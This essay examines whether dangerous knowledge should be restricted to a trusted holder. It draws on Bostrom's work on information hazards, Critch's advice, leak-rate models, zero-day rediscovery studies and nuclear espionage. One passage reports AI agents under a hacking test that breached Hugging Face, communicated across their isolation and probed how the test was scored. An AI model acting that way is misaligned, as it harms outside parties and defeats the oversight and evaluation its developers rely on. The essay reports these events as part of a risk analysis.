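# Restricting dangerous knowledge to a trusted holder: what the argument requires and how it can be checked

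## The argument for a trusted holder, and its terms

Some true information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or a working design for a thermonuclear weapon, would let whoever has it cause harm on a very large scale. According to the trusted-holder argument, the best way to limit this hazard is to leave the information with a trustworthy party, the holder, who decides who else gets it. The holder can be a scientist, a company, a state or an international body. In a demanding version of the argument, the holder shares the information only with people who reason well about the risk of human extinction.

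Physicists faced the problem in the 1930s, when a few of them realized that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Biologists face it in research on dangerous pathogens, as do developers of artificial intelligence when a system has capabilities they would not want everyone to have.

### Knowledge and capability

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or help someone do it. *What are information hazards?*, a guide to the term from Convergence Analysis, stresses that the hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The guide also warns against applying the term to a whole field such as biology. It recommends the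 weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way the information might do harm.

Some of Bostrom's categories of hazard are easier to hold than others. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a genome or a blueprint, which a holder can lock up. An idea hazard can arise without specifics. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and rivals who learn that somebody has built one know that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because an adversary must search through countless ways of doing harm and gains from any hint about where to look. Visibly guarding a secret can provide such a hint. Bostrom's example of suppression backfiring is *Spycatcher*, a book he describes as rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher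 tried to ban it.

He also describes a development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge gives people new powers with bad consequences. The rest of the argument depends on distinguishing hazardous knowledge, which is the information itself, from hazardous capability, which is the power to do the harm. A person can have the capability without the knowledge. For example, somebody who asks an AI system to break into a computer network may succeed without ever learning how the attack worked.

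A holder can ration a capability, monitor how people use it and withdraw it, but it cannot take back knowledge it has shared. Bostrom applies this to biology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019): a society could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers who sell it as a service, rather than let anyone buy a synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI is structured access, in which people use a system through a controlled service without receiving the system itself. Under vetted access, the holder also checks a user's identity, organisation or purpose before opening a restricted capability. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the capability, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them.

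### The case for restricting anything

In the 2011 paper, Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, since people may well invest too little in finding and sharing information even after taking its dangers into account. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose power comes chiefly from access to classified material. The paper ends with two positions, one for steering research away from dangerous areas and one for almost unlimited freedom of inquiry, and does not choose between them. Anyone who wants to restrict a piece of knowledge therefore needs a reason specific to that knowledge.

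"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. When Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody could have known that a bomb would be harder to make than that.

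The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, states have no dependable way to solve problems between them, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Civilisation counts as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies or world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

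Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. He estimates that reforming half of them would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many such people it would take for a new technology to ruin civilisation, and halving their number covers only a small part of that range. The hypothesis supports a trusted holder most directly when the same logic is applied to access. Halving the number of people who have a hazard would reduce the risk little, while cutting it from millions to a few dozen would cover several orders of magnitude.

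The support has limits, and Bostrom states some of them. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, because it cannot prevent someone else from discovering the same thing independently. He does see value in screening laboratory staff more closely during the first few years of a dangerous biotechnology, while it still takes specialist skill and equipment, because the delay would give others time to prepare defences. But the general remedies he examines are much stronger policing and global governance, which are public powers and very different from a private party keeping a secret. Some of the vulnerabilities he describes also have nothing to do with wide access. In the one he calls "safe first strike", a few powerful states have both the means to devastate the world and an incentive to use them, so limiting the capability to a few holders gives no protection.

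### Critch's advice

A more personal version of the idea came up in a July 2017 Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch*. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, and Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. Critch is an AI safety researcher and former stock trader. Aguirre described a case where the dangerous knowledge was a prediction rather than a set of instructions. He asked what governments and companies would do if Metaculus came to show convincingly that superintelligent AI was likely within ten years.

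Critch replied that the discoverer of any potentially dangerous idea should not write a blog post about it right away. The discoverer should find three close and trusted people who reason well about human extinction risk, and ask them to think about the consequences and whom to tell next. The circle should then widen slowly, the way a software company gives a new feature to a few users before releasing it to everyone. It stops widening once it is clear that the idea is harmless, or once the group has worked out what the danger is and what to do about it. Critch asked for very little at the start, only that the discoverer share the worry with friends "for like a day or three". He also warned discoverers not to assume that nobody else would reach the same idea.

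He wanted people who reason well about extinction because, in his view, expertise in nuclear engineering or AI does not include that skill. He said few experts have ever spent an hour with a piece of paper working through how humanity might die out. Part of reasoning well is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. About ninety of every hundred events that a calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely occur. A forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Someone who answers "50%" to each of a hundred questions, half of which turn out yes, is perfectly calibrated, but the answers are useless because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones.

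The argument for restricting dangerous knowledge depends on how small risks add up across many people. An idea with a 1% chance of being an extinction threat feels safe to the person who has it. But Critch said that if a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing extinction, someone probably has a good chance of doing it. He didn't calculate the combined risk. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the hundred causes extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The probability passes 50% at the 69th person.

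That number depends on two assumptions. The first is that the hundred people's risks are independent. If they are all working on the same idea, and the 1% reflects doubt about whether that idea is deadly, the total stays at 1% however many of them there are. The second, which is implicit, is that every extinction threat ends in extinction. Critch moves from an idea that is 1% likely to *pose* an extinction threat to a person with a 1% chance of *causing* extinction, but people can avert threats. If only one threat in ten ended in extinction, each person's chance would be 0.1% and the total about 9.5%.

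Even so, the calculation is a fair argument for an easy precaution. If a few days of consultation cut each person's chance from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall from 63% to 9.5%. Critch offered no evidence that consultation helps nearly that much, but what Bostrom calls the unilateralist's curse is a reason to expect it to help somewhat. When many people can each release something on their own, and they differ in how dangerous they judge it to be, the probability that somebody releases it approaches certainty as their number grows, even if all of them mean well. The person who releases it has probably underrated the danger, and friends can correct that kind of misjudgement.

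Consulting others has risks of its own, as Szilard found. He wanted other physicists to stop publishing work that led towards a chain reaction. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining spread the idea. His approach was close to the procedure Critch would recommend eight decades later. He went to colleagues, then to Albert Einstein, and he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, whose government responded by building the bomb.

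### A weak form and a strong form

Critch's advice to consult careful people first is the weak form of the trusted-holder argument. The strong form says that only people who have demonstrated calibrated reasoning about extinction risk may have access to the knowledge at all. This strong form is a reconstruction that turns Critch's test for whom to consult into a test for who may know. Critch did not propose it, and one of his remarks counts against it. He thought it very hard for one person, or three, or perhaps even ten, to work out how to manage an extinction risk, so the group had to grow.

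Some people in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, hold a position between the two forms. They consider almost any insight about AI potentially hazardous. They argue that far more people and money are going into building superintelligence of any kind than into building a safe one, so a published insight is likely to help careless developers more than careful ones, even when its author meant it for safety. They would therefore have trusted alignment researchers share research ideas only privately with one another. Critch, by contrast, would widen the circle unless somebody finds a reason to stop. The stricter policy also treats an entire field as hazardous, which Convergence Analysis advises against. Its supporters can answer that they are worried specifically about who gains more from each publication. But they concede that no system for sharing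 such work privately exists, and until one does, they advise many researchers to keep quiet.

People have long disputed whether secrecy on that scale is possible. Its defenders need not believe that anything known today is imminently dangerous. They can argue that a careful project builds up a lead over careless ones if it starts withholding its work early, and that it could never do so if it shared everything until the danger was obvious. Critics object that people can hide a trade secret, which is small and self-contained, but not a large body of knowledge that many of them must keep developing while they change jobs and talk to one another. Each side has a point, depending on how much the holder is trying to hide. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, guesses that AI companies already have an internal store of alignment research that they can never publish because it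 is too close to their commercial secrets. If he is right, companies can keep at least some sizeable bodies of knowledge unpublished, though that is easier than keeping them from rivals.

### The premises

The strong form of the argument requires much more than the weak form. It has two premises about the hazard and seven conditions on the holder. This list is a reconstruction, and neither Bostrom nor Critch gives it.

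1. Some knowledge or capability would let a small number of people do harm on a very large scale.
2. If everyone can get it, somebody will probably do that harm, by intent or by mistake.
3. Exclusivity: nobody outside the holder's control has the knowledge or an equivalent, and this lasts long enough to matter. Rediscovery can end it, and so can an insider, meaning anyone whom the holder has given legitimate access.
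4. Judgement: the holder estimates the risk well, which takes discrimination as well as calibration.
5. Restraint: the holder acts on its judgement even when that is costly to itself, for instance when a rival is about to profit from going ahead.
6. Checkability: outsiders can find out whether the holder meets the other conditions without learning the secret in the process.
7. Choice of users: the holder can tell which other people would be safe with the hazard, and admits only them.
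8. Right to decide: the holder has the authority to make this choice for everyone who bears the risk or goes without the benefit.
9. Better than the alternatives: holding leads to less harm, all told, than publishing the knowledge or never producing it.

If all nine are true, the hazard should stay with the holder.

Bostrom's 2019 paper bears mainly on the first two premises, and one can accept both and still reject every proposed holder. The conditions are also more separate than the word "trusted" suggests. A brilliant forecaster may be corrupt, an honest one may employ a spy, and a government with the right to decide may judge badly. If each of the seven conditions had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be only about 48%.

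That figure treats each condition as either met or unmet, but most come in degrees. A secret that lasts only five years may be worth keeping if defenders can use that time. Conditions can also fail together, since a holder that lacks restraint has reason to resist inspection. Partial failures have to be weighed against the alternatives. Restricting knowledge to a flawed holder may still do less damage than posting it on a public website, but it may do more than never running the experiment.

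Critch's weak form of the argument can hold even if most of the listed conditions fail. A discoverer who talks to three friends before posting an idea needs it to stay secret for only a few days. The friends must judge it reasonably well and stay quiet, but nobody has to claim a right to withhold it permanently.

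## How long the knowledge stays with the holder

Exclusivity can end through rediscovery or through loss, when an insider gives the knowledge away or a thief steals it. A simple model puts both on the same scale. If outsiders rediscover the knowledge at a rate of r a year, and each of N insiders leaks it at a rate of p a year, the probability that exclusivity survives to time t is

exp(−(r + Np)t)

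The insiders can be people or whole organisations. The half-life, the time after which the holder has a 50% chance of still being the only one with the secret, is 0.69 divided by (r + Np).

Real values of p are hard to find, but even small risks add up quickly. If we assume that each partner organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the knowledge in a year, and that nobody rediscovers it, the half-life is about 17 months with 50 partners and about 4 months with 200. Access programmes can also grow after launch, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing has, so a holder that accepted the risk at the initial N may find it too high a year later.

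The formula assumes that each insider's risk is independent of the others, which is rarely true. If all 50 partners reach the secret through one contractor, and that contractor is the only weak point, there is a single 1% risk instead of fifty, and the half-life is 69 years. Most real arrangements fall between that and the 17 months for fifty independent risks. But the holder may have forgotten to count a shared contractor as an insider, so the true N can be larger than the number of partners.

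Not knowing p also affects the chance that the secret lasts. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and is the same for all 50 partners. The average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting five years is about 39%, compared with 8% if p were known to be 1%. The secret will probably last if the partners are careful (0.1%), but will probably leak within a year if they are careless (1.9%). Time without a leak is therefore some evidence that they are careful, provided the holder would notice a leak.

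### Designing a bomb from the library

In the spring of 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to learn whether a small country could design an atomic bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the project's declassified records. The laboratory assigned two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a "credible" design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, using only open literature and unclassified computing help. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

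The laboratory worried that the committee overseeing the physicists might hint that they were on the right track, even by a facial expression, so it let the two groups communicate only in writing. The physicists also had to avoid contact with classified information, although anything they designed became secret as soon as they wrote it down.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. The team chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler uranium design used at Hiroshima, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers noted that a real government might have cared more about quick results. By the end of 1966 the team had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. After the team's last briefing, James Frank, the weapons designer who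 edited their report, told them its explosion would have been on the order of the one at Hiroshima.

So by the mid-1960s, secrecy about the design protected the United States much less than people might have assumed. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department official named Fulton told colleagues that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control. Unlike the wartime scientists who designed the first US bombs at Los Alamos, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. No holder could easily have taken back that knowledge or those publications. Bostrom would call the knowledge that a bomb was possible an idea hazard, and the published work was spread across many papers that were mostly about something else.

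The experiment is limited evidence of how easily a country could get a bomb. Frank did not think any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the device, and the report assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. Making the plutonium would have required a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million to build and another $10 million a year to run. The team also saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing it.

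The experiment shows how long one capable team took, but r also depends on how many teams are trying, so the experiment doesn't give a value for r either. Ten such teams would probably have produced a first design sooner.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Computer security offers far more data. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that a program's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An intelligence agency that keeps a zero-day secret is much like the trusted holder, because it hopes nobody else will find the flaw while it decides what to do.

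*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents a study that Ablon and Andy Bogart did at RAND, an American research organisation. They used a private research group's data on 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, covering 2002 to 2016, to check how many of the flaws had become public. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed 5.7% of the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full fourteen years. A flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about eighteen months.

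An average life of 6.9 years, with a constant risk, corresponds to losing about 13% of the stock in a year, more than twice the headline figure of 5.7%. Part of the gap probably comes from the method. The group kept adding new flaws during each year, so some had been at risk for only a few months when Ablon and Bogart counted, and the 5.7% is a median across years. The average life is probably a better guide to how long one particular secret will last.

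*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) got higher numbers from a different kind of record. Of more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers, 12.7% had reports from at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system. These are revised figures. Shortly after the first version came out, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in it in *What You See Is What You Get*. One was that some of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's own automated testing system, which had found the same flaw twice.

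Some of the difference between the two studies comes from whose discoveries they count. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a skilled private group had chosen to keep, and waited for them to appear in public. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, including a software maker's own staff. People who report flaws for a bounty also find many that an intelligence agency would not bother to keep. Herr and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mostly using flaws rated high or critical. Their sample was also much larger, and they estimated that only about 127 of the 207 flaws in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study had dates accurate enough for this question.

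Both methods miss cases. Once a maker has released a fix, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could see rediscovery only during the short period before the fix, which makes their figures too low. But some of the duplicate reports may not be independent. Security researchers watch where well-known colleagues are finding flaws and look in the same place, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

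More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month of the first report. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for about two years before two teams found it within days of each other. If a new tool or fashionable topic leads several people to the same discovery, r is highest just after the holder makes it. The short observation period exaggerates this early clustering, but a holder would be unwise to assume that the first few months are safe.

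For a trusted holder, the RAND study is the closer match, because it followed secrets that somebody was trying to keep. Its main weakness is that it could count only discoveries that became public. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, notes that critics of government secrecy worry most about rivals who find a flaw and also keep it secret. He adds that rival agencies may search in different places, so the public figure could overstate or understate that risk. Some practitioners doubted the long lifetimes. Brown, of the security firm Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three, as quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

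### Knowledge that documents do not contain

A rival who obtains the right document may still be unable to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people carry in their skills and judgement rather than in words, equations or diagrams. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their contrast between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can store in a document or computer file and pass on without personal contact. If weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argue, the world would in an important though qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

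Frank made a similar point when he introduced the Nth Country briefings. After the war, many people believed the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would think understanding is much harder to transfer. His own experiment is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because three physicists with no weapons experience produced a workable design from books. The experiment doesn't show how much more a country would have to learn to build a bomb.

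The need for materials and institutions also slows the spread of weapons. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives an incomplete list of what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions able to run a large construction project. A leaked document could supply very little of this, which helps explain why nuclear weapons spread slowly even after the American monopoly ended in 1949. In 1995, Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* listed just five countries that had mastered the bomb since the United States, although others, such as Israel, had come close to joining them openly.

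The holder's monopoly ends when the first outsider acquires the knowledge. But the danger Bostrom describes in "easy nukes" depends on how many people have the weapon, and six states having it is very different from millions of people having it. A holder that loses its monopoly may still have helped to keep that number small.

Tacit knowledge gives much weaker protection for software. An exploit or a trained AI model is a file that works for anyone with a copy and a suitable computer, so a thief can run it without the skill that went into making it. Tacit knowledge may still slow a rival training an equivalent model from scratch, at least until some of the original team change jobs.

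### When rivals are on the same road

AI developers are all improving similar systems rather than searching for capabilities at random, so a capability that one company reaches is likely to appear elsewhere once others have made similar progress. A constant r describes this badly, because the risk that another developer reaches the capability may be low for a while and then rise steeply as the rest of the field catches up.

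The gap between closed and open-weight models is one guide to the delay. In late 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability. A company may restrict a model because it is unusually far ahead at one skill, such as finding security flaws, and open-weight models could take longer to catch up on that skill.

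Other closed developers can develop a similar capability sooner. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. By 15 April, OpenAI had announced its own restricted cybersecurity model (The Standard, 2026). This suggests that Anthropic could not count on being alone for long, although it does not show that the two models were equally capable. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that some older models can find many of the same flaws as Mythos, though more slowly and possibly less well. Exclusivity over an AI capability often depends on how much better, faster or cheaper the holder's system is than the alternatives.

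If the rest of the world will catch up in six months, leaks matter mainly during those six months. Assuming each partner has a 1% chance of leaking per year, 50 partners would have a 78% chance of reaching that point without a leak, and 200 partners would have a 37% chance. With 200 partners, a leak would probably end the holder's exclusivity before rediscovery did, but with 50 it probably would not.

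### Spies and stolen tools

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Los Alamos as part of the British team in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, weeks before its first test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The United States had been keeping the design secret, but its main rival had already had it for four and a half years when Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

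His case shows that a holder can lose exclusive knowledge before it loses exclusive capability. Exclusive knowledge of the design ended in 1945, but the exclusive capability lasted until 1949 because Soviet scientists still had to check the information, obtain uranium, make plutonium and learn to build the device. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two.

The theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) had much faster consequences. The agency had reportedly used one of them, EternalBlue, for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the Windows flaw it exploited. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, after the agency learned of the theft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about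 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The attack came less than a month after publication because the attackers did not have to build a factory or train a workforce.

Herr and colleagues mention that other attackers had already found and used only one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers release. They advise scepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five represent. Still, in that small sample, the agency lost four secrets to theft that others were not known to have found. Clary points out that the RAND figures leave out theft. An agency that relied on their average life of 6.9 years would therefore be ignoring theft, which is how EternalBlue got out.

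### Putting a number on leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how often insiders reveal secrets. He wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories would need too many people to keep quiet. He used three exposed cases: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI. From these he derived a leak rate, in the best case for secrecy, of about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, keeping the risk of exposure below 5% would limit a group to about 2,500 people for a secret lasting five years, or about 125 for one lasting a century.

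At Grimes's rate, a partner organisation that gave 2,500 of its staff access to a restricted model would have about a 1% chance of a leak each year, which matches the assumed p. But his estimate is shaky, with errors in both directions. He chose only conspiracies that had been exposed, which overstates how often people leak. For PRISM, he counted about 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff, though far fewer would have known about the programme. That understates how often each person who knows a secret leaks it.

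Grimes's original mathematics also had an error, for which he later published a correction. As members of a conspiracy died, the calculated chance that somebody had already exposed it could fall, even though exposure cannot be undone. His formula limits the yearly leak rate to one however large the group becomes, while in the simpler model above the rate keeps rising with N.

Grimes's rate of four in a million looks very optimistic for a secret that foreign governments are trying to get. At least three people (Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass) passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. If about 5,000 people worked there for two years, that is roughly 3 spies per 10,000 people per year, or about 75 times Grimes's rate. At the Los Alamos rate, an organisation would reach a p of 1% after giving access to 33 people. Three spies in one wartime laboratory are a poor basis for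 a general law, however. A holder can lower the risk by giving each insider less to betray, for instance by splitting the secret between them.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, which were to use it to find and fix security flaws. The Standard, carrying a Reuters summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the plan and had used the model regularly in the roughly two weeks since. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems.

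One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group combined these with information from a data leak at Mercor, another company in the AI supply chain. Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The Decoder reported no sign that the group had accessed Anthropic's own systems.

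Under the assumed figures of 50 partners and 1% a year, the chance of a leak on any particular day is about 1 in 730, so a breach on the first day is some evidence against the model. It would be less surprising if p were much higher than 1%, or if an announcement made a leak more likely because curious people learned from it that there was something worth finding. One incident is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The incident also attracted attention because the access succeeded, and failed attempts elsewhere would not have made the news.

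The way the model was exposed makes the independence assumption look worse. Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor leak to an earlier breach of a software tool that Mercor used. That breach may itself have followed from problems at another supplier. A weakness several companies away from Anthropic helped to expose a model that Anthropic was guarding. A count of Glasswing partners would not have included any of those companies or the contractor.

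Yet the loss was less final than the theft of EternalBlue, because the group apparently had no copy of the model, only access to a service, and Anthropic could close the account. When a holder can end each leak, the risk depends on how much of the time somebody unauthorised has access. At the assumed rates, if each leak lasted two weeks, outsiders would have access about 2% of the time with 50 partners and about 7% with 200. That may be tolerable if they use the model for something harmless, such as building websites, but it is less reassuring if an attacker needs only one afternoon. Users also keep anything they learn from the model after the holder has cut them off.

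AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a machine-written summary based on a single news source, describes a later case, an October 2026 test of Anthropic's internal systems by the security company Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers reportedly used an AI agent to reach some sales, personnel and IT data. According to the summary, Anthropic confirmed the access but said that the researchers had not reached its source code, its models' trained parameters or customers' conversations with its AI systems. Anthropic also said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. If the account is accurate, the outer layer of the company's defences was weaker than it should have been, but the test largely did not examine the protection of the models themselves.

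### When the held system causes the harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

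The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it publicly on the 16th. OpenAI, the holder, did not find until the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its own technical report.

This happened without any outsider stealing or rediscovering anything. In the model, exclusivity stayed intact throughout, because it measures only who has a capability, not what the capability does while the holder has it. Human insiders can also do harm directly. The FBI concluded, for example, that a government scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But having fewer human insiders would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. An AI holder therefore faces a further risk, which remains even if N is zero and is likely to be highest when the holder is testing the abilities it wants to keep from others.

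### How much time holding buys

The table gives half-lives for leaks and rediscovery combined. It uses the assumed leak rate of 1% a year per partner and the annual rediscovery shares from the two studies of software flaws.

| Partners | No rediscovery | 5.7% a year (Ablon) | 21.9% a year (Herr and colleagues, Android) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 11.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 4.4 years | 2.0 years |
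| 50 | 17 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 200 | 4.2 months | 4.0 months | 3.7 months |

The main risk is rediscovery for a holder that tells nobody, and leaks for one with 200 partners. For AI, even the top row probably overestimates how long the holder's advantage lasts, since rivals may catch up within months whatever the holder does. For a nuclear weapon, it may underestimate this, because an outsider with the design still needs plutonium.

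How much the time is worth depends on what people do with it. Software flaws are a favourable case, since a fix can make knowledge of the flaw harmless. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and repair more than 270 flaws. But a fix must also be installed. Microsoft released one for the EternalBlue flaw about two months before the WannaCry attack, which still spread through computers whose owners had not installed it. For a lethal virus there may be no fix as quick as a software update, and a few months of secrecy would achieve little unless somebody used them to develop vaccines or improve screening.

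Admitting more defenders as partners shortens the time the knowledge stays exclusive but increases the expected work done in that time, which is N/(r + Np) partner-years. With Android's rediscovery rate and a p of 1%, 10 partners would complete about 29 partner-years of work, 50 about 67, and 200 about 89. The total cannot exceed 1/p, or 100 partner-years, however many partners join. These figures assume that all partners are equally useful and do not duplicate one another's work, so the real gain from increasing the number of partners from 50 to 200 would probably be smaller.

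If rediscovery is impossible, however, 10 partners and 200 partners would both achieve an expected 100 partner-years before a leak, and the larger group would only finish sooner. A holder has good reason to bring in many defenders when rivals are close behind, but can start with a few when they are not.

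## Whether good judgement about extinction risk can be tested

A holder that misjudges the danger can waste all the time gained by secrecy. It may withhold a harmless discovery that would have saved lives, or share a lethal one because the risk looked small. To prevent such mistakes, the strong form of the trusted-holder argument requires the holder to admit only people who have demonstrated calibrated reasoning about extinction. This assumes that such reasoning can be demonstrated.

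Good judgement can be tested on ordinary questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the tournament questions are about world politics and resolve within a year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a monthly survey of AI forecasts, reports that Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so their records owe more to skill than to luck. It is much harder to show that anyone has the same skill at forecasting extinction.

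### Scoring a forecaster

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and square it, then average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

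q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. Forecasters who want a good score should therefore say what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Suppose that 10 of 100 events happen. Somebody who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. Another forecaster says 80% for ten of the events, eight of which happen, and 2% for the other ninety, two of which happen. She is about as well calibrated but scores 0.036, because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In general,

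Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

where b is the base rate, the share of events that happened. For the person who always says 10%, the calibration error and the discrimination are both zero, which leaves 0.1 × 0.9. Her discrimination term is about 0.054.

If one in a hundred worrying ideas is actually deadly, a holder that therefore gave each one a 1% chance of being deadly would have no reason to restrict one idea rather than another.

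The Brier score also barely penalizes mistakes about small probabilities. Saying 1% when the truth is 3% adds 0.0004 to the expected score, the same as saying 60% when the truth is 62%. A logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes the first mistake about 16 times as much as the second, but it still can't be calculated without known outcomes.

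### Rare events and single events

Suppose a holder says that each of the hazards in its care has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the true figure is 3%. A reasonable test would wrongly reject a correct 1% no more than 5% of the time, and would catch a true 3% at least 80% of the time. With p₀ for the stated probability and p₁ for the true one, the number of independent events it needs is approximately

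n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

| Stated probability | True probability | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 1% | 3% | 236 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,402 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough when so few of the events happen. For a stated 1%, an exact calculation gives about 262 events, where the holder fails if six or more of them happen. The holder is wrong by a factor of three in every row of the table, but each tenfold drop in the probabilities means it takes roughly ten times as many events to detect the mistake. At one outcome per century, 236 outcomes would take 23,600 years.

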